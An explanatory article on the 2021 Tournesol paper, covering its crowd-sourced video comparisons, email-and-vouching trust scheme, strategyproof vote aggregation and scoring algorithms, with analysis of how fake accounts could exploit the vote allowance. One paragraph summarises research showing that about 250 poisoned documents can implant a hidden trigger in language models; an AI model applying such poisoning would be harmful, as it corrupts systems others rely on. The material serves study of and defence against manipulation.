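# The 2021 Tournesol paper: a proposal for a public, secure database of human judgments

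## The paper and its case for a public database of human judgments

Tournesol (French for "sunflower") is an open-source website where volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos and mark which one more people should see. Software turns these comparisons into a public score for each video, and the site recommends the videos that score well. The Tournesol Association, based in Switzerland, runs the site. In 2021 sixteen authors described the platform and the reasoning behind it in "Tournesol: A quest for a large, secure and trustworthy database of reliable human judgments". The first author is Lê-Nguyên Hoang and the second is Louis Faucon. Most of the sixteen had ties to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and nearly all are listed under the Tournesol Association. The manuscript seems to date from late May 2021, based on a screenshot of the site's top recommendations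 on May 27, and it came out as a preprint in July.

The paper's central claim is that nobody can make recommendation algorithms safe until somebody has built a large record of human judgments that attackers cannot corrupt. Much of the paper describes the Tournesol site, which was already running by the time of writing. The paper then lists fourteen unsolved research problems and appeals for money, programmers and volunteers.

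Faucon's research at the time was on teaching software. In his EPFL doctoral thesis, *Learning Analytics for Adaptive and Self-Improving Learning Environments for Inductive Teaching* (2021), he developed methods that use a student's answers to estimate how the student tends to reason, and then choose the next example accordingly. In one experiment, 222 students sorted images into categories. They sorted by different features, and negative feedback swayed them only briefly. Faucon defended the thesis on 23 July 2021, the same month as the preprint. Tournesol also has to infer what people think from a series of small choices, but the authors did not record who did what, so no part of the design can be credited to him alone.

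Faucon co-wrote two related works. *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health* by Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi (2020), which the Tournesol paper cites under the year 2021, credits the Tournesol proposal to an earlier text by Hoang. *Solidago* by Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022) describes, in its September 2024 version, the scoring software that the site had adopted a year earlier. *Solidago* lists the names after Hoang's alphabetically, so Faucon's position as fifth of nine doesn't show how much he contributed.

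### What recommendation algorithms learn from

A recommendation algorithm is software that chooses which content to show each user of a platform such as YouTube. It relies on records of what people did before, rather than a list of good videos supplied by its designers. In a post explaining its system, YouTube gives the example of a viewer who likes tennis videos. If other people who like the same videos also enjoy jazz, the system may suggest jazz. YouTube says the system uses more than 80 billion pieces of such information, which it calls signals.

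YouTube has changed its choice of signals over the years. It relied on clicks until 2011, when it learned that people often click on a video and then don't watch it. It added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 percent. But people also watch things they later regret, so the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict how everyone who did not reply would have answered. YouTube also counts likes, dislikes and shares, and its help page now lists "Not interested" clicks.

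Anyone who can open an account can produce nearly all of these signals. In *Secure statistics for collaborative algorithmic governance*, a set of conference slides, Hoang (2023) compares ordinary online activity to voting and describes a huge industry that exists to steal the vote. The scale of the fakery is hard to measure from outside, but in *Strategyproof Learning*, a companion paper that Hoang co-wrote, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2021) cite a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts within two years.

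### Poisoned data and the defences against it

Data poisoning means corrupting the data an algorithm learns from to change what the algorithm does. The attacker doesn't need to alter the program. When the data are votes, one attacker can cast many of them through fake accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack.

A system has Byzantine resilience if a minority of participants behaving arbitrarily can change the result only to a limited extent. It is strategyproof if contributors serve their own interests best by reporting their true preferences. Suppose five people score a video from 0 to 10, and their honest scores are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6. The average is 5.2. If one of the two who favour a 6 reports 10 instead, the average becomes exactly 6. The average is fairly resilient, since one person in five can move it by at most two points, but it is not strategyproof, because that person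 gained by lying. The median (the middle score) stays at 5 whether that person reports 6 or 10, so they gain nothing by lying. But if the same person opens six fake accounts and has them all report 10, the median becomes 10.

Farhadkhani and colleagues define strategyproofness precisely. They consider a contributor who knows everyone else's data and wants the result to be as close as possible to some preferred outcome. The system is α-strategyproof if, once this contributor has answered enough questions honestly, the result is at most (1 + α) times as far from the preferred outcome as it would be after the most effective lie. The bound allows an arbitrarily small error and an arbitrarily small chance of failure. When α is zero, answering honestly is the contributor's best strategy. This property is rare. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a deterministic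 voting rule that respects unanimity and chooses among three or more options can be strategyproof only if one voter dictates the result. Farhadkhani and colleagues also explain why Byzantine resilience is not a substitute for strategyproofness. Byzantine-resilient methods usually assume an honest majority and often discard outliers, which in a political dispute can amount to silencing a minority.

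### From influence to a database

The Tournesol paper starts with the influence of algorithms, which now select what billions of people learn about public health or politics, as journalists, teachers and officials once did. There is good evidence that recommendations direct people's attention. In the public-health article, Hoang and colleagues cite YouTube's chief product officer, who said recommendations produced 70 percent of views, and according to YouTube's post, they account for more viewing than either subscriptions or searches. The evidence that recommendations change minds is weaker. The article relies on a Facebook experiment with 689,003 users, in which removing a tenth of the negative posts from people's feeds made their own posts slightly more positive within a week. YouTube maintains that recent independent studies do not find its recommendations steering viewers towards extreme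 content. The argument holds either way, because control over what a large share of people watch is valuable enough to attract attacks.

The rest of the paper's argument depends on the claim that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted". If outsiders can write the training data, a determined one can decide what the algorithm does. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) later found in *IndirectAD* that fake accounts equal to 0.05 percent of a platform's users, or 500 accounts on a platform of a million people, could noticeably shift what a recommendation algorithm promotes. They tested this on public benchmark datasets, and a live platform with staff looking for fake accounts may be harder to manipulate.

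A small amount of poisoned data can also affect a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used the same 250 documents to implant a hidden reaction to a trigger phrase in models of very different sizes. For the largest model, these documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and 100 documents were not enough. By contrast, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a model's overall loss of quality grows with the share of its data that is poisoned. How strictly the data must be controlled therefore depends on the harm to be prevented. Promoting a single video or false claim is probably closer to implanting a hidden trigger than to causing general damage, which supports the Tournesol paper's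 argument.

They go further and hold that no algorithm can be secure once most of its data sources are malicious. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) had already described the difficulty in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. If half the data are fake, the fakes can copy the pattern of the real half around a different centre, and no one can tell from the data alone which half is real. But the three researchers also showed that even when honest data are a small minority, an algorithm can often return a short list of answers, at least one of which is about right. Fake data do little harm if they are close to the honest data, and form a separate cluster if they are far away. A few verified examples, on the order of log *m* for a list of *m* candidates, are then enough to pick out the right answer.

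Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, study a problem much like Tournesol's, in which a crowd rates items and most of the raters may be hostile. A manager who checks some items by hand can still collect almost all the good ones. The number to check is on the order of 1/(βε²), where β is the share of good items and ε is the share of bad ones the manager will tolerate in the result, and it does not grow with the crowd. However, halving the share of honest raters multiplies each rater's workload by about eight. Accuracy also remained a weak point for years, because earlier methods yielded only rough lists, which left a large error in the final answer even with verified examples. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) addresses this problem.

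The claim about malicious majorities therefore holds for an algorithm that has only its data to work with, but it does not establish that the trusted database has to be large; a small one might be enough. These results assume that the honest data all reflect one underlying truth, which the algorithm has to recover. That assumption fits poorly when contributors honestly disagree about whether a political video deserves a wide audience, and whoever did the checking would be settling the dispute for everyone else. This at least partly supports the paper's conclusion, though it makes disagreement a better reason than fraud for wanting many contributors.

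Knowing who gave a judgment also doesn't show that the judgment is sound. Farhadkhani and colleagues call data from known users necessary for safety but clearly not sufficient. The word "reliable" in the Tournesol paper's title describes an aim. The authors expect many contributors to judge without thinking through the side effects of showing a video to millions, and they expect young, technology-minded men to take part more than others do. They would like to estimate people's volitions, meaning what people would prefer to prefer after reflection, but list this as an unsolved problem. The public-health article had proposed relying on experts but warned that they go wrong outside their field, citing a Nobel laureate in physics who rejects the consensus on climate change. The 2021 paper lists giving experts extra weight as another open problem.

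The 2021 Tournesol paper concludes that no learning algorithm of the time was safe, and that a secure database of human judgments is needed before a safe one can be built. This is a fair warning about systems that learn from whatever strangers do online, but it is too broad as a claim about every learning algorithm, since some learn from data that their makers collect and check themselves.

They also connect the database to the alignment problem, which they describe as making an algorithm's objective (the quantity it tries to maximise) safe and desirable to optimise. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to surveys is a small example, because each measure was an imperfect substitute for what the company wanted. Surveys still measure viewers' satisfaction, whereas Tournesol collects judgments about what many people should see. YouTube accepts that the two can differ. A viewer may be very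 satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company still does not want to recommend it. The authors do not know how to turn a database into an objective. They call this arguably the hardest of their problems, partly because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people or machines aim at it. Even a successful Tournesol would have little effect unless the large platforms used its results, a point made in the public-health article.

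### Why the judgments should be public

YouTube already has human judgments that it controls. External evaluators around the world assess the quality of information in videos and channels, and the company trains its system to imitate their decisions and applies it to every video on the site. It demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. After it began doing so in 2019, people in the United States spent 70 percent less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. A company that recruits its own raters faces little risk from fake accounts, so security alone gives it no reason to publish their judgments.

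*Tournesol* (2021) argues for making the judgments public so that researchers can study them, outsiders can audit them, and other people can build on them, eventually in language models that produce text worth spreading. YouTube's post mentions public guidelines for its evaluators but no public ratings, and outsiders cannot tell from guidelines alone whether the evaluators followed them. The French government also supports open data of this kind. It runs a website where people compare the answers of AI language models, and *compar:IA* (2026) presents the open release of the resulting data as a way to let researchers find its biases. Users may prefer an answer for its style or because it came faster, and some may vote without reading both. Publishing the data lets people other than the collector find such flaws and correct for them, though it does not remove them.

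Making judgments public can put contributors at risk, as the Tournesol paper acknowledges. In *Solidago*, Hoang and colleagues give the example of someone who risks retaliation for endorsing content critical of a government, an employer or a colleague. The platform therefore lets people keep a judgment private, but third parties cannot audit private judgments, so attackers could exploit them. Publishing judgments also helps attackers. The definition of strategyproofness assumes that a scheming contributor knows everybody else's data, which is pessimistic for a closed system but close to the truth for a public database. Tournesol thus needs strategyproofness more than a closed system would, and Hoang and colleagues admitted that the theorem they had did not quite cover their platform.

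## How judgments were collected and contributors verified

In spring 2021, contributors to Tournesol compared YouTube videos by picking two and moving a slider between 0 and 100. A score of 0 meant the left video was far better, 100 meant the right one was, and 50 meant the two deserved similar scores. By default, contributors judged only which video "should be largely recommended". They could add nine other criteria, skip any of them, and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 3. They also chose for each video whether to make their judgments public.

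Contributors chose which videos to compare. A browser extension for Chrome and Firefox added a button to YouTube that saved a video for rating later. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) wanted the site to suggest pairs but had not worked out how. A comparison is most informative when it involves a video with few ratings or connects videos that nobody has yet compared, but people find it easiest to compare videos they have just watched. Later versions of the extension mostly make comparing easier. For Firefox, Tournesol advertises a comparison panel that opens in one click below a YouTube video. On the Chrome page, updated in April 2025, it invites people to compare what they just watched or import their YouTube history.

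The 2021 site also recorded how long each answer took and how the slider moved. The authors hoped to use this data eventually to tell careful judgments from hasty ones.

### Comparisons instead of stars

Tournesol asks contributors to compare videos instead of rating each one on a Likert scale, such as one to five stars. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues feared that contributors would overuse the two ends of such a scale, and that the same rating would mean different things from different people. If only very rigorous people reviewed a mathematics video, it could get a lower reliability score than a sloppier video on another topic with less demanding reviewers. In a comparison, the same reviewer applies the same standard to both videos. The researchers also expected comparisons to capture finer differences.

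This solves only part of the problem, because Tournesol contributors also rate how much better one video is than another, and they differ in how they do that too. In the first data, two contributors had rated similar videos, but one kept the slider near the middle and the other pushed it towards the ends. The authors attributed the gap between the two contributors' scores to rating style rather than real disagreement, and listed correcting such habits as an open problem.

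Comparisons also take more effort. In *Tournesol* (2022), a paper they later renamed *Solidago*, Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues concede that the extra effort probably drives some contributors away (August 2023 version). But they hope it leads to more thoughtful judgments, and they cite research by Agan and colleagues in which such judgments were less biased against people outside the rater's own group. They would also like to use direct assessments such as likes. Later work in this line of research includes *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), which combines comparisons with ratings.

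By August 2023 the slider used whole numbers from -10 to 10, with negative numbers favouring the first video. A 75 on the old slider corresponds to a 5 on the new one. If someone compares the same two videos again, only the latest answer counts.

The main question had also changed slightly, with contributors now choosing which video "should be more largely recommended". Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues explain that contributors should put themselves in the algorithm's place and decide which video they would include more often in a recommendation box with limited space. This suits a comparison better than the 2021 wording, since recommending one video takes a place from another.

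### The ten criteria

The 2021 Tournesol paper makes one criterion the default, on the grounds that it is what ultimately matters for a recommendation algorithm and that more criteria might overwhelm newcomers. The nine optional criteria describe particular qualities.

| Criterion | What a high score should mean |
|---|---|
| Should be largely recommended (default) | Many people should see the video |
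| Reliable and not misleading | Nearly all viewers come away with a more accurate picture of the world, despite their biases |
| Important and actionable | The video covers something with major consequences and offers plans that could have a large effect |
| Engaging and thought-provoking | It attracts a wide audience and makes people curious or willing to question their beliefs |
| Encourages better habits | It motivates viewers to improve themselves |
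| Clear and pedagogical | Viewers can follow everything that leads to the conclusion |
| Layman-friendly | A very large audience can understand it |
| Diversity and inclusion | It celebrates diversity and appeals to minority groups |
| Resilience to backfiring risks | It is safe to show to all sorts of viewers, with little risk of misunderstanding |
| Entertaining and relaxing | It entertains and relaxes viewers |

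The project's wiki had longer descriptions of the criteria, but Hoang, Faucon and colleagues warned researchers not to assume that contributors had read them. Most people would probably rely on each criterion's name. A score for "resilience to backfiring risks" may therefore reflect several different ideas of what backfiring means.

In the first data, most of the criteria were only weakly correlated, which the authors took as a sign that their choice of criteria was reasonable. However, videos that scored well on "reliable and not misleading" also tended to score well on "clear and pedagogical" and "resilience to backfiring risks", and "important and actionable" went together with "encourages better habits". The correlations were weaker among the top 10 percent of videos. The authors had expected this because of Berkson's paradox, a side effect of selection. If a video can reach the top by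 being either clear or important, the top group will include videos with only one of these qualities, so the two will look less related than they are.

These correlations reflect the contributors as much as the videos. A few people had supplied most of the ratings, so the correlation between reliability and clarity could come from how those few people rate. Contributors may also tend to move every slider in favour of a video they like.

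The authors also found more than 50 Pareto-optimal videos, meaning those that no other video beat on every criterion. Many others would have qualified after the removal of three videos or fewer. The authors saw this as a reason to let users set their own priorities, and the site let users choose how much each criterion mattered, then ranked videos by the weighted sum. But a large number was to be expected with ten criteria, because a video needs only one strong score to avoid being beaten on all of them, and even random scores would leave many videos unbeaten. The authors themselves gave the number of criteria as an explanation, and they also suspected that contributors were mostly rating videos they already thought worth recommending.

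Tournesol still uses separate criteria. Its *Pipeline* page, which documents the current scoring software, describes a program that runs on one named criterion at a time.

### Confidence and privacy

A confidence of 0 had the same effect as skipping the criterion. Higher values affected the contributor's own scores for the videos and the contributor's influence on the global scores. The confidence rating seems to have disappeared by August 2023, when Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues listed five items in each record of the main dataset: the contributor, the two videos, the criterion and the judgment. The software instead estimates how uncertain a score is from the comparisons behind it. Contributors have one fewer question to answer, but they no longer have a direct way to say they are unsure.

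Contributors set privacy by video rather than by comparison. If a contributor marks a video as private, all of their comparisons involving it stay on Tournesol's server and out of the public dataset, even if the other video is public. Private judgments counted towards global scores in 2021. By 2023 they counted half as much as public ones, because outsiders cannot check them. The lower weight reduces the influence of contributors who keep their judgments private for fear of retaliation.

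Tournesol's published scores may reveal something about contributors' private judgments. As of August 2023, Tournesol did not provide differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that published results reveal very little about any one person's data. If only one person has rated a video, its published global score could reveal roughly what that person thought of it.

Tournesol also asked contributors for their degrees, expertise and demographic details, and let them keep these private too. The 2021 algorithm did not use the details that contributors kept private. The authors were considering extra voting rights for people from underrepresented groups, which would have given contributors a reason to misstate who they were.

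### One person, one account

To keep out fake accounts, Tournesol needs evidence that each account belongs to a human who has no other account. Computer scientists call this evidence proof of personhood, and Hoang, Faucon and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that no reliable method of obtaining it worked at scale. They used email addresses instead. The team kept a list, by hand, of trusted domains where an attacker seemed unlikely to be able to create many fake email accounts. The list included epfl.ch, who.int (the World Health Organization) and rsf.org (Reporters Without Borders).

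Email addresses at gmail.com or personal websites did not qualify. The owner of a personal domain can create as many addresses as they like. The authors also worried that an intruder could take over an honest owner's domain and use it to create accounts.

They called the solution highly imperfect. It could not rule out fake accounts, and it excluded most potential contributors, because most people have no address at a university or a similar institution. It also relied on Tournesol's own team to choose which institutions to trust. The team was still choosing them in August 2023, when Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues left collective management of the list of trusted institutions to future work. But the list is public, so anyone can object to what is on it.

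Cryptocurrencies limit fake accounts by giving influence to whoever contributes computing power, storage or money, so an attacker gains nothing from extra accounts alone. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues rejected these methods because they favour the rich and because a very rich attacker could still take control.

Vouching was meant to let more people become verified. In the 2021 scheme, any account could declare that another belonged to a person who used no other account. Each account with a trusted email address had a certain amount of vouching power, and a newcomer who received enough of it became verified. The 2021 paper describes vouching as a feature of the site in one place and as a plan for the near future in another, so it was probably not in full use. The authors were still looking for a version that attackers could not exploit.

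### How LipschiTrust spreads trust

Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues later developed an algorithm named LipschiTrust. It builds on EigenTrust, which resembles PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them. One can picture a walker who follows vouches from account to account and occasionally restarts from an account with a trusted email. The more often the walker visits an account, the more trust that account has. They found no existing variant of EigenTrust that limited the effect of a single account, so they added a ceiling.

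Contributors with a trusted email address start with a trust of 0.8 and everyone else starts with 0. Vouches then add to these amounts. If contributor *n* has given *k* vouches in total, each of them has a weight of 1/(5 + *k*), and the trust of a contributor *m* is

trust(*m*) = min{ start(*m*) + 0.8 × Σ trust(*n*) / (5 + *k*), 1 },

where the sum covers everyone who has vouched for *m*. Since each person's trust depends on that of others, the software repeats the calculation until the numbers settle. The remaining error shrinks by at least a fifth in every round, and about 120 rounds are enough for 7,000 accounts at the precision Tournesol uses.

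A fully trusted person, with a trust of 1, who vouches for one friend passes on 0.8/6, or about 0.13. Someone with only the starting trust of 0.8 passes on about 0.11. If the fully trusted person vouches for a second friend, each friend gets 0.8/7, or about 0.11, so the first loses little. The 5 added to the number of vouches keeps this loss small by acting as five imaginary vouches whose trust goes to no one. Without it, the first friend's share would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 when the second was added, which would give people a reason to stop vouching.

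Trust falls quickly along a chain of vouches. If the friend whose trust is 0.13 vouches for one more person, that person gets less than 0.02. An outsider needs vouches from eight fully trusted people, none of whom has vouched for anyone else, to reach full trust, whereas three colleagues with trusted email addresses can all reach it by vouching for one another. LipschiTrust therefore admits people whom the 2021 email check excluded, but it still gives people at recognised institutions a large advantage.

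Fake accounts gain nothing by vouching only for one another. An account has positive trust only if a chain of vouches connects it to someone with a trusted email address, so an attacker has to deceive or recruit a real contributor, or become one. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues proved a limit on how much one contributor's vouches can affect trust. If the software deletes all of those vouches and recalculates, the changes in everyone's trust add up to at most four times the contributor's own trust after the deletion. The multiple is four because the contributor passes on at most 0.8 of their trust, the recipients pass on at most 0.8 of that, and so on, and 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ... adds up to 4.

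An attacker can get fairly close to the limit. If a fully trusted contributor vouched for a hundred fake accounts that all vouched for one another, the fakes would have a total trust of about 3.2. The dishonest contributor could thus have the weight of about four honest ones, counting their own vote, but further fake accounts would add little.

The theorem limits what someone can do with vouches but does not cover the trust that comes with an email address, so the scheme's security still depends on the hand-kept list. An attacker who obtained ten mailboxes at a trusted university, for example, would start with a total trust of 8 before any vouching.

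### From trust to voting rights

In 2021 only verified contributors affected the global scores. Others could compare videos and get their own scores, but their judgments did not affect what the site recommended to everybody. A verified contributor's weight on a video grew as *R*/(3 + *R*), where *R* was the number of comparisons they had made with that video. Three comparisons gave half of the maximum weight, and nine gave three quarters.

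The later system gives every account some voting power. For each video, the software adds up the trust of everyone who has rated it, counting private raters at half. It then allows extra votes for people with little or no trust, up to 2 plus 10 percent of that total. It uses these votes to raise everyone below a certain level to that level, which it sets as high as the limit on extra votes permits, up to a maximum of 1. A public rater's voting right is the larger of this level and their own trust.

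If ten untrusted accounts publicly rate a video that no trusted contributor has rated, they share the two extra votes and get 0.2 each. A hundred such accounts get 0.02 each. One or two get a full vote each, so a genuine newcomer can have a real effect on an obscure video. An attacker who uses more than two accounts still gets only two votes in total.

The fixed allowance is also the weak point, because on a video with one fully trusted rater, untrusted accounts can together hold up to 2.1 votes against that rater's one. The table below shows the most votes untrusted accounts can hold as the number of trusted raters grows, assuming all trusted raters have full trust and rate publicly.

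| Fully trusted raters | Maximum votes for untrusted accounts | Their share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 23% |
| 50 | 7.0 | 12% |

With three fully trusted raters, the untrusted accounts no longer have a majority, and their share falls to about 9 percent as more trusted raters join. But the allowance for untrusted accounts applies to each video separately, so an attacker with a few dozen accounts can use it again on every video that trusted contributors have neglected. Even with a majority of the votes, the attacker would not fully control a video's score, because the scoring software also limits how far each vote can move it.

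The half weight for private judgments does not help much here. The software counts untrusted private raters at half when calculating how many extra votes they use, so it sets the minimum level twice as high before halving their votes. On a video that nobody else has rated, a hundred untrusted private accounts get 0.02 votes each, the same as if their judgments were public. An attacker with at least four accounts can hide their judgments on such a video from outside checks without losing influence.

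Tournesol has kept these settings as defaults. The *Pipeline* page, which describes the system of the *Solidago* paper, lists the half weight for private judgments, the allowance of 2 and the extra 10 percent. Tournesol's *Trust propagation* page, which documents LipschiTrust, gives the August 2023 paper's values of 0.8 for trusted email addresses, 0.8 for each step and five imaginary vouches. The site's operators can override a default, but anyone can download the software and the public data and test other values.

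## How comparisons become scores

Tournesol's software turns slider positions into two kinds of score. An individual score comes from one contributor's comparisons, and a global score combines all contributors. In 2021 the software computed both at once, separately for each criterion, by searching for the scores with the smallest total penalty, or loss. Hoang and colleagues took this design from Licchavi, a learning framework by Farhadkhani and colleagues.

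### The 2021 formula

The loss had three terms:

Σ ln(1 + exp(*tr*)) + λ Σ *w* |θ − ρ| + λν Σ ρ²

Here θ is a contributor's individual score for a video and ρ is the video's global score. The sum with the logarithm runs over all comparisons and grows when a contributor's scores fit their answers badly. The sum with the absolute difference penalises the gap between each individual score and the global score, in proportion to the contributor's weight *w* on that video. The sum of squares pulls global scores towards zero. The constants λ and ν set the strength of these last two sums, and Tournesol used 1 for both.

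In the fit term, *t* is the left video's individual score minus the right video's, and *r* is the slider position rescaled to the range −1 to 1. If a contributor puts the slider at 90, a strong preference for the right video, *r* is (90 − 50)/50 = 0.8. If the right video leads by one point, *t* is −1 and the penalty is ln(1 + exp(−0.8)), or 0.37. If the left video leads by one point, the penalty is 1.17, so the software moves the scores to put the right video ahead. The paper's text describes *r* = 1 as a preference for the left video, which contradicts its slider and formula.

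The fit term comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for contests with a winner and a loser. In this model, a one-point lead means the contributor is *e* (about 2.7) times as likely to prefer the higher-scored video as the lower-scored one.

The tie to the global scores compensates for sparse data. For example, an unverified contributor, for whom the software held the global scores fixed, might make a single comparison between two videos that both have a global score of 0. That comparison gives them a weight of 0.25 on each video. If they put the slider at 70, the comparison is too weak to overcome the tie, and both individual scores stay at 0. If they put it at 90, the comparison is strong enough, and the scores end up about one point apart.

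### One voter, one unit force

A squared difference would pull the global score harder the further it was from a contributor's score, which would reward extreme scores. An absolute difference pulls equally hard at any distance. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) call this principle "one voter, one vote with a unit force" in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*. They picture each voter pulling a point towards a preferred position with a force of one, until the forces cancel out. On a line, the point comes to rest at the median.

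On Tournesol in 2021, each contributor pulled a video's global score towards their own score with a force equal to their weight on the video, which was 0.5 after three comparisons. With λ and ν at 1, the pull back towards zero was twice the global score. The two forces balanced at 0.25, so a lone contributor with this weight could move the global score no further than that from zero, whether their own score was 1 or 100. Four such contributors who agreed could move it to 1.

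This limit mattered because a few people had supplied most of the ratings. It also gave the constants a large effect while the site was small. Hoang and colleagues found that video rankings were sensitive to both λ and ν, and they planned to lower ν as more people joined. With many active contributors, the constants would hardly matter and each global score would approach the median of the individual scores.

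The unit force does not always make honesty the best strategy. A median on a line is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can gain by lying, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the gain from lying has no fixed limit when voters pull on a point in two or more dimensions. Licchavi reduces the problem by applying the pull to each coordinate separately. In Tournesol, each video is a coordinate. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that Licchavi is strategyproof if enough honest answers reliably reveal a contributor's preferences and the fit term splits into separate parts for each coordinate. They also proved that without such conditions, the gain from lying has no fixed limit in Licchavi either.

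Hoang and colleagues admitted that the theorem did not quite cover Tournesol, mainly because each comparison involves two videos. An answer that raises one video's score lowers the other's, so a contributor may have a reason to misstate their opinion of one video to help another. They thought the unit force suggested that Tournesol was reasonably strategyproof, but they had not proved it.

### What the slider lost

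The Tournesol paper also acknowledges a fault in its fit term. When the slider is in the middle, *r* is 0 and the penalty is ln 2, whatever the scores are. A contributor who chooses the middle to show that two videos deserve equal scores therefore has no effect on the fit. Under the paper's formula for weights, that comparison would still increase the contributor's weight on both videos.

Other slider positions lost information too. Unless *r* was 0, the penalty kept shrinking as the preferred video's lead grew, so a slider at 55 and a slider at 100 would both have pushed the scores apart without limit if not for the other two terms. A stronger preference made the comparison push harder, but it did not determine how far apart the scores should be.

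The formula also did not adjust for how each contributor used the slider, so the differences in rating style that the authors had noticed in the first data carried over into the individual scores.

Solidago, the software that has run Tournesol since September 2023, first calculates each contributor's scores from that person's comparisons alone, then puts everyone's scores on a common scale, and finally combines them.

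### From slider positions to score gaps

For the individual scores, Tournesol adopted a model from Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*. The model's user first decides how answers would be distributed if two videos were equally good. Tournesol uses the uniform distribution, which makes every slider position equally likely in that case. If one video leads by *t*, the model multiplies the probability of each answer *r* by exp(*rt*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *r* is positive when the answer favours the leading video. The average answer is then

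coth(*t*) − 1/*t*,

which is 0 when the videos are equal and approaches 1 as the lead grows. The penalty for a comparison is now ln(sinh(*t*)/*t*) − *rt*, and it is smallest when the average answer for the gap equals the contributor's actual answer. A middle answer therefore pulls the two scores together, and a half-strength preference gives a gap of about 1.8.

The software also applies a prior, which pulls every individual score slightly towards zero. The table shows the gap in scores with and without the prior for a contributor who has made only one comparison. The slider now runs from −10 to 10, and the table gives its distance from the middle.

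| Slider distance from the middle | Gap without the prior | Gap with Tournesol's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 | No finite gap | 10.0 |

The gaps depend heavily on the choice of a uniform distribution. People who find two videos equally good probably answer near the middle more often than at the ends, and a distribution that reflected this would turn the same answers into different gaps. Fageot and colleagues leave open how the scores depend on this choice.

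The scores have been proved monotone, meaning that if a contributor changes an answer in a video's favour, that video's score rises. The proof covered data with at most one comparison per pair of videos. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) extended it to repeated comparisons. It also noted that the model gives a score of zero to anything nobody has compared.

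Fageot and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a single comparison, such as a misclick, can change a contributor's scores. The limit grows as the prior weakens, and with Tournesol's weak prior it is well over a hundred points. The later steps have to protect against hostile contributors.

The slider's 21 positions are a compromise between precision and ease of use. In simulations with 500 items and a fifth of all pairs compared, Fageot and colleagues found that the error fell toward that of a continuous slider as they added positions.

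Solidago also estimates the uncertainty of each score by finding how far the score can move in either direction before the contributor's answers become *e* times less likely. A score with a large uncertainty has less influence in later steps.

### Putting contributors on one scale

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) addresses differences in rating style with an algorithm called Mehestan. In the paper's example, everyone agrees that four items deserve −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half of the voters score only the first three and report −3, −2 and 0. The rest score only the last three and report 0, 4 and 6. Averaging the reports for each item gives −3, −1, 2 and 6, so the gaps between neighbouring items are 2, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 1.

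Mehestan rescales people's scores using the items they have in common. Rescaling each person's scores separately, for example to run from 0 to 1, does not help, because the two groups scored different sets of items. Allouah and colleagues proved that any reasonable method of this kind fails. The two middle items, which both groups scored, are 2 points apart for the first group and 4 points apart for the second, so halving the second group's scores, to 0, 2 and 3, puts both groups on the same scale. The first group's scores are then 2 points lower on both shared items, and adding 2 makes them −1, 0 and 2. The combined scores are −1, 0, 2 and 3, which have the right gaps.

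With real data, different pairs of people suggest different corrections. Mehestan treats each suggestion as a vote and limits the effect of any one voter. A stricter limit requires more voters. Allouah and colleagues proved that Mehestan recovers a unanimous opinion if enough voters score each item and every two voters have scored some pair of items in common, with neither voter giving both items the same score. For the four-item example, with each voter's effect on the final scores limited to 0.1, their formula requires 1,280 voters per item. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem provides little assurance for a video with ten contributors.

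In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, Mehestan recovered the true scores better than rescaling each person separately, except when the data were so sparse that few voters had items in common. A limit of 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest, and improved it considerably when some voters were malicious.

Most Tournesol contributors have compared too few videos for the original method, which would also be too slow for the site's small server. In *Solidago*, Hoang and colleagues therefore build the common scale from at most 100 people, choosing those who have compared the most videos among contributors with a trust score of at least 0.1. The software then fits everyone else to that scale. The trust requirement is low, since a single vouch can give a score of 0.13. An attacker who obtained one vouch and compared enough videos could therefore help set the scale, although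 the limits on each person's effect would still apply.

The software then corrects for contributors' tendency to rate videos they already consider good. Without a correction, an average video on Tournesol would have the same score as a video nobody had rated. Solidago shifts the scores so that about 15 percent of rated videos fall below zero, on the assumption that this share is less worth recommending than a random YouTube video. Hoang and colleagues chose the figure by looking at the distribution of scores, and did not measure the quality of random videos. Finally, the software divides all scores by a measure of their spread. Many scores lie more than 30 standard deviations from the mean, so Hoang and colleagues chose a measure that leaves about 10 percent of the scores off the scale.

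### A quantile instead of a median

A plain median would combine the scores poorly because most videos have few raters. If only one person has rated a video, the median is that person's score, however extreme. Allouah and colleagues solve this by adding a pull towards zero, as the 2021 formula did. Solidago keeps this pull but replaces the median with a 20 percent quantile, the score that a fifth of the votes fall below.

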